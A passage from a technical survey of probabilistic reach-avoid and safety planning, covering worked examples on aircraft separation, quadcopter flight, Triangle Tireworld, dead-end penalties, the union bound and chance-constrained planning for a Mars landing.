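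A one-step example worked out by hand in the paper shows how much an adversary lowers the guaranteed probability of success. A number v has to land within 1/4 of zero in a single step without leaving the range from −2 to 2. The next value is 2v + a + d + η, where the controller picks a and the adversary picks d, both between −1 and 1, and η is random noise spread evenly over the same range. If v is between 1/4 and 1/2, the controller's best choice is a = −2v, which cancels the 2v term. The adversary's best reply is d = 1 or d = −1, and the probability of success is then 1/8, compared with 1/4 when there is no adversary (d = 0). The difference is larger farther from zero. At v = 0.7, the controller can still achieve 1/4 without an adversary, but the guaranteed probability against one is 0.

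In this example, assuming an adversary lowers the guaranteed probability of success but does not make the policy worse. If there is no adversary, the cautious choice of a still succeeds with probability 1/4 from both starting points, as high as any other choice. In general the policy also performs worse, because a pilot who assumes hostile intentions will turn away from traffic that would have passed at a safe distance.

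In a practical example from air traffic, two aircraft fly at 6 nautical miles per minute, and each can fly straight or turn left or right at one degree per second. The first must stay at least 5 nautical miles from the second, whose pilot may do anything within these limits, while a random wind disturbs both. The three-dimensional state consists of their relative position in the plane and their relative heading. Ding and colleagues used 15-second steps, a horizon of 2.5 minutes and a grid of 121 × 81 × 73 points (about 715,000).

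The result is a map of the lowest conflict probability that the first pilot can guarantee from each relative position. Outside the region where this probability is 1% or more, the first pilot can keep the required distance with a probability of at least 99%, whatever the other pilot does. The best policy is to fly straight when the aircraft are far apart and to turn as the second one nears the edge of that region. The map and the policy can be computed before the flight and stored as a lookup table. However, the 99% figure comes from a grid without an error bound, and Ding and colleagues say it is an open question whether such grids converge in the adversarial case. They also say gridding is practical only up to about four continuous dimensions.

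### Replacing the maximum by inequalities

One way to get past that limit starts by describing the value function with inequalities. The recursion takes a maximum over actions, and a maximum is the smallest number at least as large as every entry. For the survey plane, with arrival by step 2, "go" has value 0.88 and "hold" has value 0.80, so the value V of being en route is the smallest number that satisfies V ≥ 0.88 and V ≥ 0.80.

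Written out for all states, this becomes a linear program, the minimisation of a linear quantity under linear inequalities. Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2017), in *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes*, solve one for each time step:

$$\min_V \int_{K\setminus T} V(s)\,\nu(ds)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(s) \ge \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a\big]\ \text{ for all } s \in K\setminus T \text{ and all } a.$$

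The weighting ν determines how much each region of the state space counts. With continuous states, the program has infinitely many unknowns and inequalities, so Kariotoglou and colleagues simplify it twice.

Writing V as a weighted sum of a few hundred bell-shaped functions leaves only the weights to compute. Any such sum that satisfies all the inequalities is at least as large as the true value function. The overestimate carries over from step to step but never becomes an underestimate, so the result at step 0 is an upper bound on the best reach-avoid probability.

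They then impose the inequalities only at randomly chosen pairs of a state and an action. With M weights and

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(M + \ln\frac{1}{\beta}\Big)$$

samples, the solution violates the inequalities on at most a fraction ε of all pairs, with confidence 1 − β. For M = 100, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01 this takes 4,184 samples. The upper bound is now only probable, and it weakens as the horizon grows because the values of ε and β add up over the steps. After five steps with these settings, the theory promises with 95% confidence that the computed value is an upper bound with a probability of at least 75%.

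In Kariotoglou and colleagues' test problem, a point has to reach a small box around the origin within five steps without leaving a larger box. The dimensions in the table count states and controls together, so 8 means four of each. They measured the achieved probability by simulating the resulting policy 100 times from each of 100 starting points.

| Dimensions | Bell-shaped functions | Sampled pairs | Mean gap between computed and achieved probability | Computing time per step |
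|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 4,184 | 0.07 | 6 seconds |
| 6 | 500 | 20,184 | 0.10 | 2¼ minutes |
| 8 | 1,000 | 40,184 | 0.22 | 16 minutes |

With five obstacles in the box and seven steps, the gap was 0.19 in eight dimensions and each step took 23 minutes. The best achievable probability should be above what the policy achieved and probably below what the program computed, but a gap this large leaves its value quite uncertain.

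An upper bound can show that a specification is out of reach, since no policy will succeed with probability 0.9 if the bound is 0.8. But it can't show that a particular policy is safe, which is usually what a safety engineer wants to know. In *Semidefinite Programming for Stochastic Reach-Avoid*, Držajić, Kariotoglou and colleagues argued that bounds which hold only with some probability are hard to use for verification. They replaced the bell-shaped functions with polynomials and used a condition based on sums of squares. Because sums of squares are never negative, this condition enforces the inequalities at every state instead of at sampled ones, so the upper bound is certain again.

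Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, combined all time steps in a single linear program and extended the approach to pure safety problems. They concede that it is not computationally more efficient than dynamic programming. Their example is a robot in a room 50 metres square with interior walls. It turns to a chosen heading, which it hits only approximately, and then drives 3 metres. It has 100 steps to reach one corner without touching a wall.

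The first 20 steps of the recursion took 90 seconds with a grid of 100 × 100 points and 5,355 seconds with a program using 20 × 20 bell-shaped functions. Much of the difference arose because the grid method stored its transition probabilities once, while the program drew new samples at every step. The storage needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the grid method would lose this advantage in larger problems. The bell-shaped functions also tended to give higher probabilities than the grid, which is consistent with their derivation as an upper bound. However, neither method's results are actual bounds, because Schmid and Lygeros estimated the transitions from random samples in both cases.

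### A set of safe starting points without a grid

A guarantee requires a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability. Gleason, Vinod and Oishi (2017), in *Underapproximation of Reach-Avoid Sets for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems via Lagrangian Methods*, get one by replacing probabilities with sets. They use the version of the problem in which the system must be in the target at step N, and assume the next state is f(s, a) + w, with an independent random disturbance w at each step.

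Choose a bounded set E of disturbances, and look for the starting states from which a controller can succeed against every sequence of disturbances in E. From such a state, a run can fail only if at least one disturbance falls outside E. All N disturbances fall inside E with probability $\Pr(w \in E)^N$, so if $\Pr(w \in E) \ge \beta^{1/N}$, the controller succeeds with probability at least β. The set of suitable states follows from a backward recursion on sets:

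$$D_0 = T,\qquad D_k = \{\, s \in K : f(s,a) \in D_{k-1}\ominus E \ \text{ for some action } a \,\}.$$

Here $D_{k-1}\ominus E$ is the set of points that stay in $D_{k-1}$ no matter which disturbance from $E$ is added to them. Each backward step shrinks the set to allow for the disturbances, then enlarges it by what the controller can correct.

Suppose a position on a line must be within 1 of zero after two steps without leaving the range from −2 to 2. The controller can shift it by up to 0.5 per step, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.3. Let E run from −0.6 to 0.6, which covers 95.4% of the noise. Working backwards one step, the target shrinks by 0.6 to ±0.4 to allow for the noise, then grows by 0.5 to ±0.9 because of the control. A second step backwards gives ±0.8. The controller therefore succeeds from anywhere in ±0.8 with probability at least 0.954² ≈ 0.91. The true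 probability there is above 0.99. The bound is low because it counts every run with a disturbance outside E as a failure, although the controller can usually correct for such a disturbance.

This caution becomes a bigger problem over long horizons. To guarantee a success probability of 0.9 over 100 steps in the same example, E would have to cover 99.9% of the noise, or about ±0.98. The controller cannot make up for disturbances of that size, so the set is empty after two steps backwards, even though the true probability of success from zero is about 0.999.

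In return, the method needs no grid over states, controls or disturbances. Its computing time depends on how quickly a computer can shrink, enlarge and intersect sets in many dimensions, which in turn depends on whether the sets are represented by polyhedra, ellipsoids or something else. Gleason and colleagues applied it to a two-dimensional test system and to a spacecraft docking with another vehicle, and they report much shorter computing times than with gridding. A conservative lower bound suits docking because an operator who knows that success is at least 90% likely from the present position doesn't need the exact probability to proceed.

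### A quadcopter with two layers of control

The most recent design still uses dynamic programming but applies it to a much smaller problem. In *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures*, Schmid, Choi and colleagues (2026) consider a simulated quadcopter that has to reach a target area in a cluttered space without touching the obstacles. Its state has twelve dimensions, three each for position, velocity, tilt and rotation rate. A grid with ten intervals per dimension would have a trillion cells.

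The random disturbance, however, acts only on the two horizontal coordinates. Schmid and colleagues leave the other ten to a model predictive controller, which plans a short stretch of flight, carries out the first part and then plans again. This lower layer follows a reference, without accounting for obstacles or probabilities, and brings the quadcopter to a level standstill every 2.5 seconds. At those moments the other ten coordinates always have the same values, so the upper layer needs a grid over only two dimensions. Every 2.5 seconds this upper layer picks one of 100 commands, each of which sets a horizontal velocity and how closely the lower layer should track it. The horizon is 100 seconds, or 40 commands.

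Schmid and colleagues obtain a lower bound by shrinking the safe region and the target by the largest distance that two flights starting in the same cell can drift apart in one step. The recursion then gives each landing cell the lowest value among that cell and its neighbours. They prove that the resulting number never exceeds the policy's probability of success on the continuous system, provided that the transition probabilities are exact. They compared this number with the success rate in 100 simulated flights through each of five layouts.

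| Layout | Computed lower bound | Success rate in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.995 | 0.91 |
| Letters ("ETH" and "MIT") | 0.720 | 0.59 |
| Zigzag | 0.003 | 0.44 |
| Labyrinth | 0.003 | 0.40 |
| Balls | 0.000002 | 0.10 |

In the last three layouts, the bound holds but is almost useless because the passages are long and narrow. The recursion assumes a slightly unfavorable position after every command, and a few dozen of these in a row lead to a collision with a wall. A finer grid would tighten the bound.

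In the first two layouts, the estimated lower bound is higher than the measured success rate. Schmid and colleagues attribute this to statistical error, as they estimated the transitions from 200 simulated flights per command and the success rate from 100. The 100 flights alone can hardly explain it. If the true probability in the simple layout were 0.995, the chance of nine or more failures in 100 flights would be a few in a billion. Error in the transition estimates is a more likely cause. At every cell the recursion takes the best of 100 commands, which favours commands whose 200 simulated flights happened to go well, and it does this 40 times. The numbers in the table are therefore estimates of the theorem's lower bound and can be too high.

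Recording the flights took about ten hours on a laptop processor, and the recursion took 72 minutes per layout. The same recordings can be used for every layout, because the quadcopter's response to a command doesn't depend on where it is. The policy also uses the horizon sensibly. In one simulated flight through the simple layout, the quadcopter stayed in a corner for ten steps until the noise had pushed it into a good position, then tried the narrow passage to the target.

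The design relies on linear dynamics and on noise that doesn't affect most of the state. If gusts also disturbed the tilt or the velocity, the grid would have to include those coordinates again. Stopping regularly also reduces performance, so a controller that didn't have to stop might reach the target more often than the best policy in this scheme. The theorem's lower bound would still hold for the best possible controller, but it would be even looser.

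## Driving with too few spare tyres: why the probability of success differs from expected reward

The heating and flight problems include no cost for fuel or time. In most artificial intelligence planning research, every action has a cost, and the planner looks for the policy that reaches a goal at the lowest expected cumulative cost, which is the sum of per-step costs averaged over trajectories. This objective becomes awkward when some mistakes can't be undone, as a small driving puzzle shows.

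### Triangle Tireworld

Little and Thiebaux (2007) introduced the puzzle, called Triangle Tireworld, in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*. A car has to cross a triangular network of one-way roads. Trevizan and Veloso give the rules in *Trajectory-Based Short-Sighted Probabilistic Planning*. Each time the car moves between locations, it gets a flat tyre with probability 0.5. Some locations have a spare, so the driver can always replace a flat there. A car with a flat tyre cannot move, so a flat at a location without a spare ends the trip.

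The short road has no spares. On map number n it takes 2n moves, and the car must avoid a flat on all of them except the last, because a flat on arrival does no harm. The probability of success is therefore

$$0.5^{\,2n-1},$$

which is 1/2 on the first map, 1/32 on the third and about one in 500,000 on the tenth. The long road follows the other two sides of the triangle and has a spare at every stop, so it succeeds with probability 1. It is the only policy that does. Trevizan and Veloso note that every other policy succeeds with probability at most 0.5.

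The puzzle was a reply to the success of FF-Replan, a program that won the first international probabilistic planning competition in 2004 by ignoring the probabilities. It planned as if each action had one certain outcome, and planned again whenever a different outcome occurred. The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarises Little and Thiebaux's conditions for this shortcut to fail: there must be several ways to the goal, a real choice between them, and a dead end that one choice makes more likely than another.

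Their simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help always works, while climbing down alone ends in a fatal fall with probability 0.4. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action treats the climb as certain to succeed, and picks it because it is quicker. One fix is to treat every possible outcome as a separate action with cost −log p, where p is the outcome's probability. The path with the lowest total cost is then the most probable single path, and the planner correctly calls for help.

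But this repair fails in Triangle Tireworld. On the third map the long road takes twelve moves, and all 4,096 patterns of flats lead to the goal, each with probability 1/4,096. Each successful pattern on the six-move short road has probability 1/64. The planner takes the short road because its successful patterns are individually more probable, although the long road is certain to succeed. The probability of success is a sum over all acceptable trajectories, so the road with the most probable single trajectory may not be the one most likely to reach the goal.

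Planners still get this puzzle wrong two decades later. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) presents it as a worst case for a planner that greedily pursues one intermediate goal after another, because the quickest route to the first goal leads onto the unsafe road.

### Dead ends and the price of failure

A dead end is a state from which no policy has any chance of reaching the goal. Suppose every step has a cost of 1, including the steps a stranded car spends waiting. A stranded car then has infinite total cost, so any policy that strands the car with positive probability, however small, has infinite expected cost.

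Minimising expected cost still gives the right answer in Triangle Tireworld, because the long road has a finite expected cost and every other policy has an infinite one. *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2024) states the two standard assumptions behind this method: at least one policy reaches the goal with probability 1, and every policy that doesn't has infinite expected cost. If every road carries some risk, the first assumption fails, and a driver who gets stranded on one trip in a hundred has the same infinite expected cost as one who gets stranded on ninety-nine.

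Infinite costs also cause problems for planners that estimate averages from simulated runs. Trevizan and Veloso tested a sampling planner called UCT, which normally continues its simulations with random actions. They turned off these random actions because random driving hits a dead end so often that UCT would probably have assigned an infinite cost to every state.

The usual remedy is to end a failed run and charge a fixed penalty D. Schmalz and Trevizan do this in their own experiments. The expected cost is now finite, but the best policy depends on D. Say a short road costs 2 and fails with probability 0.1, while a long road costs 10 and fails with probability 0.01, and the driver pays the road's cost either way. The long road is better when

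$$10 + 0.01D < 2 + 0.1D, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad D > \frac{8}{0.09} \approx 89.$$

| Penalty D | Expected cost, short road | Expected cost, long road |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 12 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 102 | 20 |

If a tow truck will fetch the car for a known fee, it is reasonable to set D to that fee. If failure means a destroyed aircraft or a death, someone has to invent a value for D, and choosing 80 rather than 100 changes which road the car takes. The probabilities of success, 0.9 and 0.99, don't depend on D.

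If the penalty for failure is too low, a planner that minimises expected cost can prefer a road on which the car usually fails. On the third Tireworld map, with a cost of 1 per move, a car on the short road makes just under two moves on average before it stops. With a penalty of D = 10, the expected cost is about 11.7, which is less than the cost of the twelve moves on the safe road, even if changing tyres is free. The planner would choose the short road, which strands the car in 31 runs out of 32, because those runs end after few moves and the penalty is too small to make up the difference.

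Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, construct a case where the risky choice has nothing to recommend it. The safe route always arrives, at a cost of 20. The risky route arrives with probability 0.4, at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails after a cost of 5. With a penalty of 10, the risky route has an expected cost of

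$$0.4 \times 25 + 0.6 \times (5 + 10) = 19,$$

so it beats the safe one, although it fails more often and costs more when it succeeds. The penalty has to exceed about 11.7 before the safe route wins.

They also measured how strongly the penalty D affects the result on a Tireworld map of 25 rows, with flats at probability 0.3 and extra spares at 30% of the interior locations. The planner minimised expected cost, including the penalty, while meeting a required minimum probability of success. With D = 100, the car always arrived, whatever the minimum. With D = 50, it arrived with probability of about 0.94 even when the minimum was only 0.15. The policy varied with the required minimum only at much smaller penalties, such as 5 and 20.

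### Maximising the probability of arrival

Planning researchers sometimes drop the penalty and maximise the probability of reaching the goal, an objective known as MAXPROB. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) calls this the natural primary objective when a dead end means a fatal accident. MAXPROB is the reach-avoid problem with dead ends as the states to avoid.

Planners usually solve it without a fixed horizon, and this creates a difficulty that the backward recursions for heating and flight never met. Imagine a car on a roundabout with two points, X and Y. From X the driver can go on to Y or take the only exit, which leads to the goal with probability 0.5 and to a dead end otherwise. From Y the road leads back to X. The values must satisfy

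$$V(X) = \max\{V(Y),\ 0.5\}, \qquad V(Y) = V(X).$$

The true value is 0.5, but any number from 0.5 to 1 solves these equations. A search algorithm that starts from the optimistic guess of 1 and lowers it only where the equations require will stay at 1. The resulting policy may circle for ever, since circling appears to keep the probability of success at 1.

If every lap had a cost, circling for ever would have infinite cost and the planner would rule it out. Laps in MAXPROB have no cost, which is why, as the textbook *Planning with MDPs* explains, it isn't an ordinary shortest-path problem. *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs* (Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues, 2011) therefore introduced FRET (Find, Revise, Eliminate Traps), a family of algorithms that repeatedly search, remove such loops and search again. A fixed horizon also solves the problem. With no steps left,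 X and Y both have value 0, so with one step left the recursion gives X its correct value of 0.5.

MAXPROB alone doesn't distinguish between two policies that are equally likely to arrive, even if one takes a much longer route. In 2012 Teichteil-Königsbuch proposed choosing, from the policies with the highest probability of success, the one with the lowest average cost over successful runs. Trevizan and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, also maximise the probability of success first, but they average the cost over all runs, including the cost of failed runs up to the dead end.

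The two rules can favour different policies. Suppose two policies both succeed with probability 0.9. The first costs 10 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, and the second costs 9 when it succeeds and 50 when it fails. Teichteil-Königsbuch's rule favours the second because it costs less when it succeeds. The rule of Trevizan and colleagues favours the first because its average cost over all runs is 9.1, compared with 13.1 for the second. Their rule is the better measure if fuel burned on a failed mission still has to be paid for.

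### The indicator is also a reward

Reward maximisation can still express a probability of success, because the indicator is itself a reward, received once, at the end of the run. To make this a standard problem, we add a failure state that the system never leaves and redirect every transition out of the safe region to it. The reward is 1 if the system is outside the failure state at step N, and 0 otherwise. The expected total reward is then exactly the safety probability.

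When the objective is to reach a target, the agent receives the reward when it first arrives, and the run then ends. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) formulates MAXPROB this way, with a cost of −1 for the transition into the goal and 0 for every other transition.

Kariotoglou and colleagues call the reach-avoid objective "sum-multiplicative", whereas ordinary planning uses additive costs. The failure state makes an additive reward possible because, like the memory variable for the dirty kitchen, it records one fact about the past, in this case whether the run has been safe so far.

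Without that record, no sum of rewards for the current state can, in general, have the probability of success as its expected value. The two systems described earlier are both unsafe with probability 0.001 at each of a thousand steps, the first because one run in a thousand is unsafe throughout, the second because every run is unsafe once. The expected reward at a step depends only on the distribution of the state at that step, which is the same in both systems. Any sum of such rewards therefore has the same expected value in both, yet the probability of a fully safe run is 0.999 in the first and 0 in the second.

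Discounting also breaks the equivalence. Many reward-based planners multiply a reward received t steps from now by $\gamma^t$, with γ slightly below 1. Suppose the short road in the penalty example takes 2 steps and the long road takes 10, and the only reward is 1 for arriving. With γ = 0.95, the short road is worth 0.9 × 0.95² ≈ 0.81 and the long one 0.99 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.59. The long road has the higher value only if γ exceeds about 0.988. A designer who chooses a discount factor for computational convenience may therefore trade safety for speed without noticing.

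### Counting violations

A more common per-step objective charges 1 for every step outside the safe region. For a trajectory τ, the total is the number of unsafe steps,

$$C(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{N} \mathbf{1}_{K^c}(s_t).$$

Minimising the average of C resembles minimising the probability of leaving K, but the two objectives can favour different policies. For example, policy A might enter the unsafe region with probability 0.1 and then stay there for five steps, while policy B enters with probability 0.3 and leaves after one step.

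| Policy | Probability of any unsafe step | Expected number of unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A is better by the first measure and B by the second. The right measure depends on how the harm arises. If the unsafe region is a room with high radiation, the dose grows with every step spent there, so B is better. If the unsafe region is the drop beyond a cliff edge, entering it once is fatal, so only the probability of entry matters and A is better.

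The two measures are linked by an inequality called the union bound. C is a whole number, so if it isn't zero it is at least 1. The indicator of the event C ≥ 1 therefore never exceeds C itself, and taking expectations on both sides gives

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(C \ge 1) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{N}\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t \notin K).$$

The probability that anything goes wrong is at most the sum of the probabilities that something is wrong at each step. This holds however the failures at different steps are related. How loose the bound is follows from splitting the expectation:

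$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(C\ge 1)\times \mathbb{E}_\pi[C \mid C \ge 1].$$

The second factor is the average number of unsafe steps in the runs that have any. It is 5 for policy A, so the bound is five times the true value, and 1 for policy B, so the bound is exact. For both thousand-step systems the bound is 1, which is a thousand times the true value for one system and exact for the other.

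A limit on the expected number of violations is therefore a safe substitute for a limit on the probability of any. If the average count is at most 0.01, at most one run in a hundred has a violation. The price is caution, and the caution can be expensive. If the run starts inside K, C is at most N, so

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(C\ge1)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[C]\ \le\ N\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(C\ge1).$$

The policy with the lowest expected count may thus be up to N times as likely to leave the safe region as the policy with the lowest probability of leaving it. If A and B are the only options, choosing the one with the lower expected count triples the probability of leaving.

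The count is also misleading when failures last. If a crashed car remains in the unsafe region until step 100, a crash at step 10 counts 91 times and a crash at step 100 counts once. A policy that is more likely to crash, but crashes later, can therefore have a lower expected count. Counting only the first entry into the unsafe region removes this effect, and the expected count then equals the probability of a crash instead of only bounding it from above.

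### Scratches, near misses and slivers of probability

The indicator gives every failed run the same score, which may not be what a designer wants. Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes. On the first, it scrapes a door frame with probability 0.05 and has no other accidents. On the second, it falls down a staircase with probability 0.04 and otherwise arrives undamaged. If the acceptable set excludes both accidents, the routes succeed with probability 0.95 and 0.96, so a robot that maximizes the probability of success takes the second route, despite the risk of a worse accident.

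Nested sets fix this problem. The inner set contains the runs with no contact, and the outer set also allows scrapes but no falls. The designer can then require a probability of at least 0.9 for the inner set and at least 0.999 for the outer one. The door frame route meets both requirements, but the staircase route fails the second. Computing these probabilities requires adding one variable to the state to record the worst accident so far. There may still be no policy that meets both thresholds, even if each is achievable alone.

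One can also give each state a severity h(s) ≥ 0 and judge a run by the worst severity it reaches. Because a non-negative quantity's expectation is the integral of the probabilities that it exceeds each level,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\max_{0\le t\le N} h(s_t)\Big] = \int_0^\infty \Pr\nolimits_\pi\big(h(s_t) > c \text{ for some } t \le N\big)\,dc.$$

Each probability inside the integral is the probability of leaving one of a nested family of safe regions. With a severity of 1 for a scrape and 100 for a fall, the two routes score 0.05 and 4. This score accounts for how bad each failure is without counting repeated steps, but the severities are made-up numbers, as D was. Someone also has to choose probability thresholds, though an operator can at least compare those with a record of actual runs.

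Near misses are a different problem, because a run that passes a centimetre from a wall scores as well as one that stays in the middle of the corridor. The value function does account for distance during the run, since a state near the wall has a lower probability of staying safe, but this protection is only as good as the model. Suppose a robot can pass a wall with a clearance of 0.4 metres, and its sideways error is Gaussian with a modelled standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The predicted probability of hitting the wall is about 0.00003. A wider corridor has a clearance of 1 metre, but its door is locked with probability 0.001, in which case the robot fails.

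The planner picks the narrow passage because its predicted success probability is 0.99997, compared with 0.999 for the wide one. If the true standard deviation is 0.2 metres, the narrow passage succeeds with probability 0.977 and the wide one still with 0.999. Moving the edge of the safe region 0.2 metres out from the wall would have prevented the mistake, because the model would then have predicted a success probability of only 0.977 for the narrow passage.

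Near misses are also informative when a controller learns from trial runs. If one run in a thousand fails on average, the indicator has the same value for all the others, including the near misses. Partly for this reason, training methods often replace the indicator with surrogate costs.

The remaining objection is that putting the probability of success strictly first lets cost matter only when policies tie. This amounts to setting D to infinity. Exact ties are rare, and there is no tie for the best policy in Triangle Tireworld because only one policy reaches the goal with certainty. Adding a tolerance lets the planner choose the lowest-cost policy whose probability of success is within, say, 0.001 of the best.

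Other proposals give up the strict order. Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, use a criterion called GUBS, which assigns each run a utility based on its cost and whether it reached the goal. Successful runs take priority over failed ones, but GUBS can still prefer a policy with a slightly lower probability of success if its cost is much lower. Roche and colleagues object that the risk parameter in GUBS doesn't correspond to a particular probability of success, so an operator can use it to ask for more caution but can't use it to specify a 95% chance of success.

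In 2016, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet studied whether any policy reaches a given threshold probability of success. Their procedure stops at the first policy that does, however wasteful it is. Roche and colleagues keep the threshold and minimise the average cost of successful runs. On the 25-row map with extra spares, the safest policy always arrives and costs 47.1 on average. Their method reduces this cost by 17% on average over twenty thresholds, and by 40% at most. The 40% saving is a weak argument against caution, because it comes from a policy that costs 28.4 when it succeeds but succeeds in only one run out of fifty.

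Averaging cost over only the successful runs can also favour failure over a high-cost success, because a high-cost run raises the average if it succeeds but is left out if it fails. In their algorithm, a successful run with total cost C adds C − Λ to the quantity being minimised, where Λ is a number the algorithm adjusts until the threshold is met, and a failed run adds 0. Failure therefore gives a lower value than success once a run's cost exceeds Λ. If a car has already passed that cost on the safe road, the objective can favour finishing on the dangerous one.

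## Planning at least cost under a cap on the chance of failure

Mission planners often set a limit on acceptable risk, then look for the least costly plan within it. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators checked whether each rover's probability of landing safely was above a threshold (91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity) to decide whether to correct its course. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) cites these thresholds as a reason to limit the probability of failure directly instead of assigning an arbitrary penalty to failure.

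The standard formulation minimises the expected cost over all runs, including the failed ones:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\ell_N(s_N)+\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\ell_t(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\nolimits_\pi\big(s_t\in K \text{ for all } t\le N\big)\ \ge\ \alpha.$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the cost of step t, $\ell_N$ is the cost of the final state, and α is the required safety probability. The condition on the right is a joint chance constraint, since it limits the probability of a failure anywhere in the trajectory to 1 − α.

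### Choosing a landing site on Mars

Ono and colleagues simulated a landing in East Margaritifer, using images from orbit to mark the slopes and rocks that a lander must avoid. The map covers a square 2 kilometres wide at a resolution of one metre, which gives four million possible positions. The spacecraft can correct its predicted landing point three times, by up to 3,000, then 20, then 6 metres. The random error in each correction almost always stays within 500, 10 and 2 metres respectively. The cost is the distance the rover must drive after landing to visit a required number of the nine science targets.

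Ordinary dynamic programming needs costs and constraints that are sums over steps, and a joint chance constraint isn't one. Ono and colleagues therefore replaced it with a limit on the sum of the per-step risks:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t\notin K)\ \le\ \Delta, \qquad \Delta = 1-\alpha.$$

By the union bound, any policy that meets this limit also meets the original one. The planner adds a penalty λ to the cost for every unsafe step, minimises the total by dynamic programming, and adjusts λ until the sum of the per-step risks is just below Δ. On 40 maps with randomly placed targets, this took 16 rounds and about three minutes on average.

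| Allowed risk | Computed risk | Expected driving distance | Landing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.81 m | near target D |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 644.82 m | near target E |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.54 m | near target E |

Cutting the allowed risk a hundredfold adds less than 8 metres of driving, so there is little reason to accept a risk of 1% on this terrain. The planner can also help with decisions made long before the landing. In a similar study of the Moon, with an allowed risk of 10%, allowing a flight of up to 100 days instead of 10 let the lander arrive more steeply, which reduced its landing errors and shortened the expected drive from 676.5 to 648.5 metres.

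In the second row of the table, the policy uses only about a sixth of the allowed risk. When λ passes roughly 800, the best landing point changes from D to E and the computed risk drops from well above 0.1% to well below it, so no value of λ produces a risk close to the limit.

### One failure counted many times

The sum overstates the probability of failure when failures last more than one step, as the driving problem showed. If failures at different steps are independent, the error is small for any horizon. In that case, a sum of 10% means the true probability is about 9.5%.

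Ono and colleagues also measured the error in a path-planning problem with 50 steps and five obstacles. With allowed risks of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the sums were 8.70%, 0.95% and 0.09%, and the failure rates in 10,000 simulations were 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06%. These gaps are modest, although the last rate is based on only about six failures.

If a failure is instead permanent and equally likely to begin at any of the N steps, a failed run has (N + 1)/2 unsafe steps on average. A limit of 1% on the sum therefore allows a true failure probability of 0.5% when N = 3, but only 0.02% when N = 100.

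*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where limiting the sum leaves no solution. A fishery wants to catch as much as possible over 100 steps while keeping the stock at 13 units of fish or more throughout, with probability at least 0.75. Below 13 units, the stock almost never recovers, even if fishing stops. A collapse at step 50 adds about 51 unsafe steps, so limiting the sum to 0.25 allows such a collapse with a probability of only about 0.005.

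### A flag and a price

Schmid and colleagues solve the original problem without the sum. They observe that the current state and the time may not be enough to choose the best action. For example, a robot might reach the same safe spot at the same time in two different runs. If it has been safe throughout the run, it should still take care. If it has already crossed a forbidden area, the run has failed whatever it does next, and only the cost still matters.

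They therefore add a binary flag b to the state. It starts at 1 if the initial state is safe and follows the rule

$$b_{t+1} = b_t\,\mathbf{1}_K(s_{t+1}),$$

so it drops to 0 at the first violation and stays there. At the end, $b_N$ is 1 exactly when the whole trajectory was safe. The single failure state from the driving problem wouldn't be enough here, because a failed run continues to incur costs that depend on where the system is.

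The next step is to replace the constraint with a price. Write C(π) for the expected cost of a policy and V(π) for its safety probability. The planner minimises C(π) − λV(π), which means that it receives a reward of λ if the flag is still 1 at the end. The recursion is

$$J_N(s,b)=\ell_N(s)-\lambda b,\qquad J_t(s,b)=\min_a\Big\{\ell_t(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[J_{t+1}(s_{t+1},b_{t+1})\mid s_t=s,\,b_t=b,\,a_t=a\big]\Big\}.$$

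Rewarding success with λ leads to the same choices as penalizing failure by λ, so λ acts like the penalty D in the driving problem. But the algorithm computes λ from the required probability α, so nobody has to choose it. The penalty λ also applies only once per run, however long the violation lasts.

When the flag is 0, λ no longer appears in the recursion, so the best policy is the one with the lowest cost. The planner can compute that half of the solution once and reuse it for every value of λ.

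A higher price never leads to a less safe policy. To see this, let π be optimal at price λ and π′ at a higher price λ′. Each is at least as good as the other at its own price, and adding these two inequalities gives

$$(\lambda'-\lambda)\,\big(V(\pi')-V(\pi)\big)\ \ge\ 0.$$

The right price can therefore be found by bisection. The search starts with the range from 0 to

$$\lambda_{\max}=\frac{C_{\text{safest}}-C_{\text{cheapest}}}{V_{\text{safest}}-\alpha},$$

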